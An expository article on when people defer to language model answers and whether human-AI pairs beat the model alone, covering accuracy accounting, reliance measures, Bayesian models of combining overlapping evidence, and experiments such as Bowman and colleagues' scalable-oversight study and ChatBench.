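# When people defer to language model answers, and whether the pair is more accurate than the model alone

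## What deference is and how its results are scored

Deferring to a language model means adopting its answer as one's final answer. People who ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT a question can defer, keep their own answer, or look further before deciding. Researchers study when people defer and whether their final answers are more accurate than the model's answers alone.

A layperson answering two-option questions on evidence law, the rules about what a court may hear as proof, might consult a language model that is right on three questions in four. The layperson knows only that the model is right most of the time. Copying every answer would give a score of 75% over many questions. Overriding the model when it looks wrong might raise that score, or might lower it by discarding right answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) put 192 people in much this position. Participants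 were right on 55% of questions unaided and on 71% after talking with the model, which scored 75% by itself.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a work of philosophy, distinguishes users who replace their own reasons with the model's verdict from users who weigh the verdict together with everything else they know. It favours weighing, and proposes that users defer strongly by default where the model has a well-established advantage but withdraw that deference when, for example, a comparably reliable source disagrees. Most experiments score final answers, which don't show how the user reached them, so weighing raises a user's score only if it improves some answers.

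### Three comparisons

Scoring uses three figures. Baseline human accuracy is the share of questions people get right before any help from the model. Model-alone accuracy is the share the model gets right when someone asks it directly and records its answer. Combined accuracy is the share people get right when they decide on a final answer after seeing the model's answer or questioning the model.

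A study can compare the pair with the person alone, the model alone, or whichever of the two is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" for cases where the pair outperforms the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" for cases where it outperforms the better of the two. Much of the literature calls the second result "complementarity".

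The comparisons can give different results. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The AI system was right 73% of the time on both, but the pair was less accurate than the system on the reviews and much more accurate on the birds. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people chat with a model about questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models. On the moral questions, people working with a small model, Llama-3.1-8b, were much more accurate than the model alone and somewhat less accurate than people alone, though the second difference could be due to chance.

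| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | The pair beats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language) | 55% | 75% | 71% | the person only | Recchia and colleagues |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | the person only | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | both | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Moral scenarios, small model | 79% | 49% | 72–74% | the AI only | Chang and colleagues |

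When the model is more accurate than the person, the pair can easily beat the person alone. Suppose the layperson takes the model's answer on a random four questions in five and answers the rest with the usual 55% accuracy. The expected score is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 55% = 71%, which matches the participants' score in the law and medicine experiment and requires no judgment about when the model is right. Those participants did not choose at random, but we can't tell that from their total score. Choosing at random between two sources gives an expected score between theirs, so a pair that beats the person alone is evidence only that the person gained some of the benefit of the model's accuracy. The pair can beat the model only if the person chooses the right questions on which to depart from its answers.

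The comparison that matters depends on the available alternatives. Where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a sensible goal. Elsewhere, they point out, one could use either the person or the model alone, whichever performs better. On average across the experiments they pooled, that would have been the better choice. When the model is more accurate than the person, beating the better of the two means beating the model.

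### What it takes to beat the model

Some simple accounting shows how hard that test is. Let *a* be model-alone accuracy. Let *q₁* be the share of final answers the person gets right on questions where the model is right, and *q₀* the share they get right where the model is wrong. Every question falls into one of these two groups, so

combined accuracy = *a* · *q₁* + (1 − *a*) · *q₀*

Subtracting *a* gives the pair's gain over the model:

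gain = (1 − *a*) · *q₀* − *a* · (1 − *q₁*)

The term (1 − *a*) · *q₀* is the share of all questions on which the person repairs a model error. The term *a* · (1 − *q₁*) is the share on which they spoil a right answer. The pair comes out ahead only if repairs outnumber spoilings, which means

*q₀* > (1 − *q₁*) · *a* / (1 − *a*)

The factor *a* / (1 − *a*) is the odds that the model is right, and it multiplies the harm from every needless rejection. It is 3 for a model with 75% accuracy and 19 for one with 95%.

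Suppose a person rejects only 5% of the model's right answers. If the model is 75% accurate, it gets 75 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong. The person loses 3.75 of the right answers, so they must correct more than 3.75 of the 25 errors, or over 15%, for the pair to be more accurate than the model alone. If the model is 95% accurate, they lose 4.75 right answers and must correct over 95% of the 5 errors. If it is 96% accurate, they lose 4.8 right answers and there are only 4 errors, so the pair is less accurate than the model alone even if the person corrects every error.

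These calculations hold the rejection rate fixed, but people may well reject answers less often as a model improves. They would have to for the pair to stay more accurate than the model alone. If the model is 99% accurate and people replace slightly more than 1% of its right answers with wrong ones, the pair can't do better than the model, even if people correct all its errors.

The same accounting applies to the opening case. Each of the 192 participants met one question on which the model's recorded answer was wrong, and 72 of them ended up right, so *q₀* was about 38%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, which means *q₁* must have been about 82%. Because they lost about 18% of the model's right answers, they would have needed to correct more than half of its errors to be more accurate than the model alone. They caught errors fairly well considering how little they knew of the subjects, but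 they too often ended up wrong when the model was right.

Two-option questions make people look better at overriding the model, because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. With four options or an open question, the person must also find the correct answer, and *q₀* counts only the cases where they do.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

How much a person could add to a model's accuracy depends on which questions each of them gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the opportunity as the share of questions on which the person is right and the model wrong, and the risk as the share on which the person is wrong and the model right. It also describes oracle selection, which picks the right answer whenever either party has it. The accuracy of oracle selection is a ceiling for any scheme that only chooses between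 the two answers.

The ceiling follows from counting the same questions in two ways. The oracle's accuracy is model-alone accuracy plus the opportunity, which is the share of questions that only the person gets right. It is also baseline human accuracy plus the risk, which is the share that only the model gets right. The oracle's gain over the model or the person, whichever is more accurate, is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

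Shi and colleagues collected answers to 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety and took the most common answer among three unaided raters as the human answer. The human answers were right on 62.5% of questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Only the human answer was right on 12.7% of questions (the opportunity), and only Sonnet was right on 15.5% (the risk). Perfect choice between the two would have given 78.0% accuracy, 12.7 points above Sonnet alone and 15.5 points above the human answers alone.

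The opportunity can't be calculated from the two accuracies alone, because it also depends on how often both sources fail on the same questions. For two sources that are each right 70% of the time, it ranges from zero, if they fail on the same questions, to 30%, if they never fail together. In this data, the people and the model tended to miss the same questions, which lowered the opportunity by about nine points from the nearly 22% expected if their errors were independent. The opportunity also varies with the model. When the same human answers were paired with Google's Gemini, it was 13.2%. It can never exceed the model's error rate, so people can add at most five points to a model that is 95% accurate.

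Oracle selection requires knowing which party is right, which is what the person is trying to work out. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a less demanding benchmark, the best possible use of the information in the human prediction and the AI recommendation. This seems a fairer measure of how well someone chose, while oracle selection shows the highest accuracy that choosing between the two answers could achieve. A person who can question the model can exceed both benchmarks, because the conversation sometimes produces a right answer that neither party had at the start.

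### Over-reliance, under-reliance and two biases

Over-reliance is adopting a wrong answer from the model, which lowers *q₀* in the accounting above. Under-reliance is rejecting a right answer, which lowers *q₁*.

You can tell little about a pair's accuracy from how often the person follows the model. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and people who follow it in 66.7% of cases. They score 100% if they override it only where it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only where it is right. Someone who always follows the AI scores 66.7%, the same as the AI alone. For similar reasons, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends scoring responses to correct and incorrect outputs separately, alongside overall accuracy.

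Studies measure reliance in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that compare the person's final answer with the model's and ten that also consider what the person thought beforehand. If the person and the model start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, the first method records over-reliance, while the second records no reliance because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, it can't be inferred when the two already agree. That paper defines over-reliance as giving up a right answer for the model's wrong one.

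The choice between the broad and narrow counts can change the reported rate of over-reliance a good deal. Suppose a model gets 25 two-option questions wrong. The person first answers 10 of them correctly but switches to the model's answer on 4, and makes the same error as the model on the other 15 from the start. The broad count includes every wrong final answer, so the person over-relied on 19 of 25 questions, or 76%. The narrow count considers only the questions the person first had right, which gives 4 of 10, or 40%. The narrow count isolates the model's influence, but it requires a record of people's first answers. The broad count fits better when scoring the pair's accuracy, because a wrong final answer lowers that accuracy equally whatever the person first thought.

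Two biases are often used to explain how much people defer to a model. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to information against it, which makes over-reliance more likely. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and it can lead to either under-reliance or over-reliance. Someone attached to their own wrong answer may dismiss a correct model, while someone who expects the model to be right may treat any evidence as support for it.

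### The model-alone figure is not fixed

The model's accuracy alone, *a*, depends on how researchers put the question to it. Chang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on high-school mathematics. It scored 49% when it saw five worked examples and had to reply with a single letter, and 85% when it could work through the problem and answer freely. People scored 41% alone and 70–73% with the model's help. On the same questions, the pair therefore beat the model's single-letter score by more than 20 points but fell short of its free-answer score by more than 10. Free answers do not always raise the score. On the moral questions, GPT-4o scored 80% with single letters and 72% with free answers.

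For judging deference, the free-text figure seems the better baseline, because it approximates what users would get by pasting in the question and copying the reply. An organisation deciding whether to keep a person involved might reasonably set a higher baseline, since it could also work on the prompt. Recchia and colleagues found that such work can raise accuracy. When they had their model imitate the questioning style of one participant, who had held unusually long conversations with it, its accuracy on a set of similar questions rose from 75% to 84.9%.

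Chance also affects the results, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. In 20 of the 72 cases where participants overcame a wrong recorded answer, the model had argued for the right option during the chat and never plainly contradicted itself. Those corrections are credited to the person, though the model supplied the answer. The pair is also sometimes compared with a better-equipped system than the one the person consulted. On two of the question sets used by Shi and colleagues, the models tested alone could search the web, but the versions that assisted the raters could not.

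Newer models are still sensitive to how a prompt is worded. *The Wording Effect* (2026) notes that benchmarks use only one phrasing per problem, and it measures how often a rewording that keeps the meaning turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. *Brittlebench* (2026) finds that frontier models are sensitive to prompts in much the same way as smaller ones. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether the ideas in a document came from a human or an AI, and its accuracy rose from 85.0% with a bare question to 97.0% with a structured prompt. The same change added only 1.5 points when the model judged whether a human or an AI wrote the prose.

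The 12-point difference in the model's accuracy determines whether a person who rejects 5% of its right answers can improve on it. With the bare question, the model is right 85% of the time, and the person could beat it by correcting a little over 28% of its errors. With the structured prompt, the model is right 97% of the time, so the person would lose 4.85 right answers in every hundred and could gain at most 3 by correcting every error.

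## What theory predicts about combining a person's judgment with a model's

A person and a model are together more accurate than the model alone only if the person corrects more errors than they introduce. The person can do this reliably only if they have information the model lacks and can tell when to rely on it over the model's answer. Theories of combined accuracy differ mainly in how they represent the information available to the person and to the model.

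### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

The simplest rule is to answer the questions you know the answers to and copy the model's answers to the rest. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this rule may partly explain why, in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked with a model outperformed both the model and unaided people. The rule only requires people to recognise what they know, not to judge the model's arguments or find its mistakes.

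Let *k* be the share of questions the person knows, and *m* the share of those questions that the model also gets right. Where the person defers, the pair and the model give the same answer, so any difference comes from the questions the person knows. The person gets all of those right and the model gets a share *m* of them right, so

gain over the model = *k*(1 − *m*)

A low baseline accuracy implies a small *k*. Suppose someone answers 55% of two-option questions correctly, as in the law and medicine experiment, by knowing some answers and guessing the rest. Guesses are right half the time, so *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.55, which gives *k* = 10%. If the model is right on 75% of the questions the person knows, the rule adds 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. It adds less if the person's hunches beat chance, because then they knew fewer than 10% of the answers. It could add more only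 if their guesses were worse than chance, for instance because of common misconceptions.

The same score implies more knowledge when questions have more options. Someone who scores 55% on four-option questions, and guesses at random when they don't know, must know 40% of the answers. The rule would then add 10 points to the accuracy of a model that gets 75% of the questions right.

The gain shrinks as models learn more of what people know. For the person who knows 10% of the answers, it falls from 2.5 percentage points to 1 when the model gets 90% of those questions right, and to 0.1 when it gets 99% right. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to fade because future models will probably have more complete factual knowledge.

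The rule also assumes that people who feel they know an answer are right. If they are right on only a share *c* of the questions they choose to answer, the gain becomes *k*(*c* − *m*), which is negative whenever the model is more accurate on those questions. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* and found that people who said they were very confident in an unaided answer were right 78.7% of the time. GPT-4o alone was right on 88.4% of the questions in the paper's main sample. Unless it did much worse on the questions people felt sure of, overriding it on those would have lowered accuracy.

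In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two parties who each give calibrated probabilities, meaning that the answers they call 70% likely are right 70% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. A person who is right on 70% of such answers overall may be right far less often when the model disagrees, and this can't be determined from the probabilities alone. There is a small exception for certainty, because a calibrated party who is certain is always right. It is safe to defer to them in those cases, so one party can catch the other's obvious errors.

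### Adding up evidence that overlaps

People often have some evidence about a question without knowing the answer. Kong and colleagues model this case with a framework that builds on the one in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026). In Kong and colleagues' version, a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the outset. The evidence consists of cues, such as a legal principle, a detail in the question or a pattern from similar problems. Each cue is a noisy signal of the right answer, and the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) and independent from cue to cue.

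The person has some of the cues and the model has some, and they may share a few. Each party adds up its cues into a single number, the log-odds, whose sign shows which answer the evidence favours and whose size shows how strongly. Four quantities then determine how well the pair does:

- **Capability** is the total informativeness of a party's cues, written τₚ for the person and τₘ for the model. A party with capability τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)) when it answers alone, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.
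- **Overlap**, λ, is the share of the model's evidence that the person already holds.
- **Awareness**, α, is the fraction of the overlap that the person takes into account. At α = 1 they allow for all of it. At α = 0 they treat the model's evidence as entirely separate from their own, which is called correlation neglect.
- **Trust**, β, multiplies the weight the person gives to the model's evidence. At β = 1 they apply no discount, and at β = 0.5 they halve the weight.

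The person multiplies each party's log-odds by a weight, adds the two results and picks the answer that the total favours. The weights are

*w*ₚ = (τₚ − αλτₘ) / (τₚ − α²λ²τₘ)

*w*ₘ = β · τₚ(1 − αλ) / (τₚ − α²λ²τₘ)

and the resulting accuracy is

combined accuracy = Φ(*r*), where *r* = (*w*ₚτₚ + *w*ₘτₘ) / √(2(*w*ₚ²τₚ + *w*ₘ²τₘ + 2λ*w*ₚ*w*ₘτₘ))

The top of the fraction measures how far the weighted evidence leans towards the truth on average, and the bottom measures its noise. The last term under the root is the extra noise from counting shared cues twice.

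Without overlap, the weights reduce to 1 for the person and β for the model. If the person alone is right 60% of the time and the model alone is right 75% of the time, inverting the formula for one party's accuracy gives τₚ = 0.128 and τₘ = 0.910. With full trust (β = 1), *r* = (0.128 + 0.910) / √(2 × (0.128 + 0.910)) = 0.72, and the pair is right 76.4% of the time. In this example, even ideal use of both sources adds only 1.4 percentage points to the model's accuracy.

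If the person gives the model's evidence 0.285 of its proper weight, the figure Kong and colleagues estimate from ChatBench, then *r* = (0.128 + 0.285 × 0.910) / √(2 × (0.128 + 0.285² × 0.910)) = 0.61, and accuracy falls to 72.9%. The pair is much more accurate than the person alone but about two percentage points less accurate than the model alone.

The formula also gives the minimum trust needed for the pair to beat the model. With no overlap, β must be above (1 − τₚ/τₘ)/2, which is about 0.43 in this example. Too much trust reduces accuracy far less than too little here. Giving the model twice its proper weight still yields 76.1% accuracy, because a person who overweights a better source ends up close to copying it.

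Overlap between the person's evidence and the model's reduces even the small ideal gain. This person has only 14% as much evidence as the model (0.128/0.910). If the model's evidence already includes half of the person's, the best possible accuracy for the pair falls from 76.4% to 75.4%. If it includes all of the person's, the best possible accuracy is the model's own 75%. When half is shared, someone who ignores the overlap but gives the model its full weight scores 75.2%, close to the ideal. Someone who ignores the overlap and gives the model 0.285 of its proper weight scores 71.3%. So when the person is much less accurate than the model, underweighting the model lowers accuracy much more than double-counting the shared evidence.

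Both papers argue that overlap need not change as models improve. If a model picks up cues at random from a fixed pool, the expected share of those cues that the person already has equals the person's share of the pool, however many cues the model picks up. Amin and colleagues therefore treat overlap mainly as a property of the subject area, though one that could change if models gained access to new kinds of data or if people changed what they paid attention to.

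Even if λ stays constant, the person's contribution shrinks as the model gains more of the cues in the pool, because the model then lacks a smaller share of the person's own cues. The same process raises *m* in the simple rule. The person's contribution would last longer where they have evidence the model can't get, such as what a physician notices at the bedside.

### Why an ideal user never loses

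An ideal Bayesian in this setting knows how accurate the person and the model are and how their evidence overlaps, and combines their answers by the rules of probability. Someone who did this could ignore the model's answer and keep their own accuracy, or copy it and match the model's, so the best way of combining the two must be at least as accurate on average as either alone. In the Gaussian framework, it is strictly more accurate unless one party's evidence contains all of the other's.

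The gain can be much larger than 1.4 points when a decision requires strong evidence. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A physician and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent. After one flag, the probability of disease is only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. After two, it is 83.1%, so combining the two judgments could change whether the patient is treated.

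Real users fall short of this ideal. For squared error and similar measures of loss, Amin and colleagues show that

gain over the person alone = value of the AI's new information − cost of misusing it

The first term is the improvement an ideal user would get, which is never negative. The second measures how far the person's decisions depart from the ideal ones. A better AI can raise both terms, so the actual improvement may not grow even when the potential improvement does.

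It is a strong assumption that the ideal user knows how well the AI's forecasts track the truth. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who doesn't know this and wants a rule that is guaranteed not to hurt accuracy. They split the AI's forecast into a part that can be predicted from the person's own forecast and a remainder, which is what the AI could add. To use the remainder safely, the person must know whether a higher remainder is a reason to raise or lower their estimate. If the AI's forecasts follow the person's more closely than they follow the truth, a surprisingly high AI forecast can be a reason to lower the estimate.

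Byun and Wilder prove that a gain can be guaranteed if the AI's forecasts are correlated with the truth by at least a known amount and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's. They extend this result beyond Gaussian evidence. If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee requires a more informative AI, noisier forecasts from the person, or both. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, their cautious rule improved on the person's forecasts only when those forecasts were noisier than the AI's.

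They then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models to see which case applies in practice. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of real-world forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social science experiments. Prompts that asked the model to think differently, or to correct likely human errors, made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

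This standard is demanding because it requires a guaranteed gain. Someone willing to average over their uncertainty about the AI could still expect to gain from positively correlated forecasts. The standard is also lenient because it only requires a gain over the person alone, and someone who doesn't know how good a model is can hardly be sure of beating the model.

### When the pair, the person or the model does best

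Kong and colleagues work out what happens when people ignore overlap entirely (α = 0). For any given person, level of trust and overlap, the most accurate option depends on the AI's capability. In the impairment region, the person does best alone and loses accuracy by consulting the AI. In the complementarity region, the pair is best. In the automation region, the AI is best alone. The boundaries are

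impairment ends at τₘ = τₚ(β + 2λ − 2)/β

automation begins at τₘ = τₚ(2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

When the first expression is zero or negative, there is no impairment region. The table applies these formulas to a person who is right 76% of the time when answering alone (τₚ = 1). The percentages in the table are the AI's accuracy when it answers alone.

| Overlap | Trust | Person alone is best | Pair is best | AI alone is best |
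|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | full | never | below 95.6% | above 95.6% |
| 10% | half | never | below 89.6% | above 89.6% |
| 50% | full | never | below 81.6% | above 81.6% |
| 50% | half | never | below 80.0% | above 80.0% |
| 90% | full | below 73.6% | 73.6–76.8% | above 76.8% |
| 90% | half | below 70.8% | 70.8–76.6% | above 76.6% |

This person can improve on a wide range of AI systems when there is little overlap, but with 90% overlap and full trust, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if the AI's accuracy is within a few points of the person's.

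Consulting a model can make a person's judgment worse because they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a layperson must decide whether a court would admit a piece of evidence. They remember a rule that favours admission by 3 to 1, and notice a detail that favours exclusion by 5 to 1. Together these favour exclusion by 5 to 3. They then consult a model, whose answer reflects the same rule but not the detail, and so favours admission by 3 to 1. If they treat this answer as new evidence, they count the rule twice and end up favouring admission by 9 to 5, even though the answer gave them no new information.

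Because of double-counting, improving the AI can lower the pair's accuracy, up to a point. An AI with almost no evidence has nearly neutral log-odds, so it rarely changes anyone's mind. As it gains cues, it changes more decisions, but at 90% overlap the person already has nine-tenths of the AI's cues. If the person in the table trusts the AI fully, combined accuracy falls from 76.0% to 75.1% as the AI's own accuracy rises from 50% to about 65%. Beyond that, the new cues start to outweigh the repeated ones, and combined accuracy returns to 76.0%, the same as the person alone, when the AI reaches 73.6%.

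The loss is less than one point, and it occurs only when the AI is weaker than the person. With a stronger AI, a person who double-counts still does at least as well as they would alone, but they do worse than the AI once it is good enough. This happens whenever there is any overlap, because the automation boundary then lies at a finite capability. Amin and colleagues reach the same conclusion for estimates of a continuous quantity, using a version with no trust parameter. They infer that teaching people to allow for shared evidence would keep the pair ahead of the AI for longer.

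Low trust can also make the pair less accurate than the AI alone, even without any overlap. If the person from the earlier example, who is 60% accurate, gives the AI 0.285 of its proper weight, the AI alone outperforms the pair whenever it is more than about 65% accurate.

Distrust can also help people who double-count. Only the ratio of the two weights affects the decision, and the ideal ratio of the AI's weight to the person's is τₚ(1 − λ)/(τₚ − λτₘ). If the AI is weaker than the person and there is some overlap, this ratio is below 1. Someone who ignores overlap can therefore reach ideal accuracy by distrusting the AI by the right amount. In the case where full trust lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 75.1%, half trust would lower it only to 75.8%.

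If the AI is stronger than the person, the ideal ratio is above 1 and any distrust lowers accuracy. The AI then already has most of the person's evidence, so the person should discount their own judgment instead. The theory therefore supports distrust only of systems that are less accurate than their users.

### How far the assumptions hold

The framework assumes two equally likely answers. ChatBench questions have four options, so Kong and colleagues had to treat the three wrong ones as a single outcome. The formula for a party's accuracy alone then gives about 84% for GPT-4o, which scored 88.4%, and 82% for Llama-3.1-8b, which scored 78.7%. These errors are larger than the 1.4-point gain in the worked example, so that gain is better read as an illustration than as a forecast. The assumption that the answers are equally likely matters less, because when one answer is more likely from the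 start, the regions in which the person or the AI does best alone stay at least as large.

The Gaussian assumption affects the result more, because it determines how well a person's confidence indicates whether they are right. Consider again a 60% person and a 75% model whose errors are independent. If each is equally unsure of all its answers, the best policy is always to follow the model, because when they disagree the model is right twice as often as the person (0.75 × 0.40 = 30% of all questions, against 0.25 × 0.60 = 15%). The pair then scores 75%. If the person instead knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest, using the person's answer when they know it and the model's otherwise adds 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 points, for a score of 80%. With Gaussian evidence, the pair scores 76.4%.

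The three pairs have the same individual accuracies and equally independent errors, but they differ in how well the person can tell their good answers from their bad ones. Kong and colleagues allow the cues to differ in strength, and their results still hold if the total evidence is Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption is a good approximation when someone adds up many small cues, but a poor one when a single remembered fact settles the question.

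The linear rule assumes that a person gives the model the same proportional weight on every question, which Kong and colleagues call a substantial simplification. People may instead accept some answers outright and dismiss others. Someone who copied the 75%-accurate model on a random 86% of questions and answered the rest themselves with 60% accuracy would score 72.9%, the same as someone who gave the model 0.285 of its proper weight on every question. An estimated level of trust is therefore an average, and may not describe what anyone did on a particular question.

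The last assumption, that the model's message reports its log-odds exactly, is the hardest to reconcile with a chatbot. A real reply may convey less, because a model can write just as fluently when its evidence is weak as when it is strong. The person then can't tell when to rely on their own judgment, and this brings the pair closer to the case where always following the model is best.

A reply can also convey more, because the person can check its reasoning. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the model's when they disagreed, using only the person's stated confidence and the model's average accuracy on the question. With Llama-3.1-8b, the rule scored 1.4 points lower than the real participants, who had read the model's replies. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that people used information in the replies that the two figures left out.

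Conversation can also create evidence. A follow-up question may lead the model to a consideration it had missed, or remind the person of something they had forgotten. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive limits on what any rule can achieve by combining two parties' answers and confidence, but they explicitly exclude dialogue that produces new answers. Their limits would not cover the corrections in the law and medicine experiment that came from the model's arguments during the chat. Dialogue could also lower accuracy if a person's mistaken objection leads the model to change a right answer.

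## Experiments in which people converse freely with a model

### A pair that beat the model

A person who can talk with a model can ask for its reasons, check its facts and point out its mistakes. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether such conversation is enough to get reliable answers from an unreliable model. They were studying scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, so they chose questions that experts can answer but that ordinary people and the model often get wrong.

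The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic, much weaker than current ones. Both tasks used multiple-choice questions with four options. One task used MMLU, whose exam questions often require specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, so they depended on the model, which had the full text, to find the relevant passages.

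| Accuracy in Bowman and colleagues' experiment | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The model chose a letter straight away when given the simple prompt. With the best prompt, it wrote 20 separate pieces of reasoning and answered from the one that a scoring model rated highest. The pair showed complementarity, beating even this stronger baseline by about ten points on both tasks.

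Only five people worked on each task, and the results exclude the best performer on each, who scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because the design required people who knew less than the model, and they acknowledge that this makes it harder to detect cases where the model's help achieves nothing. The remaining four answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it, while the model's own scores come from the full question sets. A random sample of 100 questions could well be a few points easier than the full set (the standard error is at most 4.3 points), so chance may explain part of the ten-point lead, though probably not all of it.

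Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which people rarely do in ordinary use. This could have taught them when to trust the model, but their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the task.

Bowman and colleagues attribute the gains to how people questioned the model. Participants wrote in their notes that they learned to trust it on facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On MMLU they often asked for definitions and individual facts before mentioning the question. Some asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question, and cleared the conversation each time so that one reply could not influence the next. One participant used several strategies on each question, clearing the conversation between them, and called this a way to "cross-examine the assistant's answers". On QuALITY they asked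 for quotations and checked them against the story.

The questioning also had drawbacks. The model usually accepted corrections, which helped when the person had found a real error but misled it when the person was mistaken. On MMLU, people's average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, going from below their accuracy to above it. When the four participants' combined vote had the highest confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right only 81% of the time.

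### Cross-examining the model or already knowing the answer

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found that longer conversations on MMLU were less likely to end with a right answer. People sent an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that ended with a right answer and 5.60 in those that ended with a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages, and each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of being right. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. On QuALITY, conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy in either experiment.

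They suggest that people may have answered the MMLU questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Under that rule, the gain over the model alone is the share of questions the person knows times the share of those that the model misses. Someone who scores 57.2% on four-option questions by knowing some answers and guessing the others knows about 43% of them. A gain of 9.8 points over the model's best score would require the model to miss 23% of the questions that person knows. The model missed 34% of all questions, so the rule could produce the whole gain without any cross-examination. It would produce less if people often had partial knowledge, because they would then know fewer answers outright.

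Hard questions may lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so long conversations could go with wrong answers even if every extra message helped. The published tests can't rule this out because they compare conversations about different questions. Comparing long and short conversations about the same question would be more informative, and this is possible with the existing data because every participant answered every question.

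The objection barely weakens the explanation's first claim. People were usually right when they answered without consulting the model, which suggests that they recognised what they knew. Its second claim, that they deferred on everything else, has weaker support. Someone who simply deferred would ask once and copy the reply, but these participants sent nearly five messages per question on average. The transcripts show that they questioned the model, but not how much this helped.

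The lack of a pattern on QuALITY is weak evidence against the objection. Hard questions should lengthen conversations there too, but the five-minute limit left little room for conversations to differ in length.

The QuALITY results also suggest that selective deference isn't a complete explanation. Recchia and colleagues note that the strategy would have been of little use there because people had no time to read the story, yet the pair's lead over the model was as large as on MMLU. People could learn something by skimming, since they scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. They could also check the model's claims against the text, which may be why questioning worked. On MMLU, someone who didn't know the subject could check the model's claims only against its own replies.

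### How the question reaches the model

ChatBench, the dataset from Chang and colleagues, is much larger. They recruited 650 people for their main study and gave them MMLU questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and nine with a chatbot, without being told its name. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. Participants earned ten cents for each right answer and had to send the chatbot at least one message, but could otherwise use it as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned them either to record their own answer before each chat or to go directly to the chatbot.

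People who answered before chatting with the model corrected 54% of their wrong answers after the chat and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones, a large gain over their accuracy alone. But people working with GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o's free-text replies to the full question on 57% of questions, and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%.

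Most of these losses occurred because the model did not give the person the right answer, rather than because the person rejected it. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 trials on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real prompt was not a near-exact restatement of the question. People often asked something related but different, or left out information needed to solve a mathematics problem.

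In nearly two-thirds of these cases, the person never received the right answer and so could not have deferred to it. Telling users to trust the model more would not have helped there, but pasting in the full question might have. A comparison of final answers with model-alone accuracy cannot distinguish cases like these from the ones in which the person received the right answer but did not use it.

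Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that people answered correctly with a model's help but that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. The model had given the right answer in 49% of these conversations with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama. In around 10%, its answer improved during the conversation. In the rest, people reached the right answer even though the model had not given it, which happened especially often with Llama.

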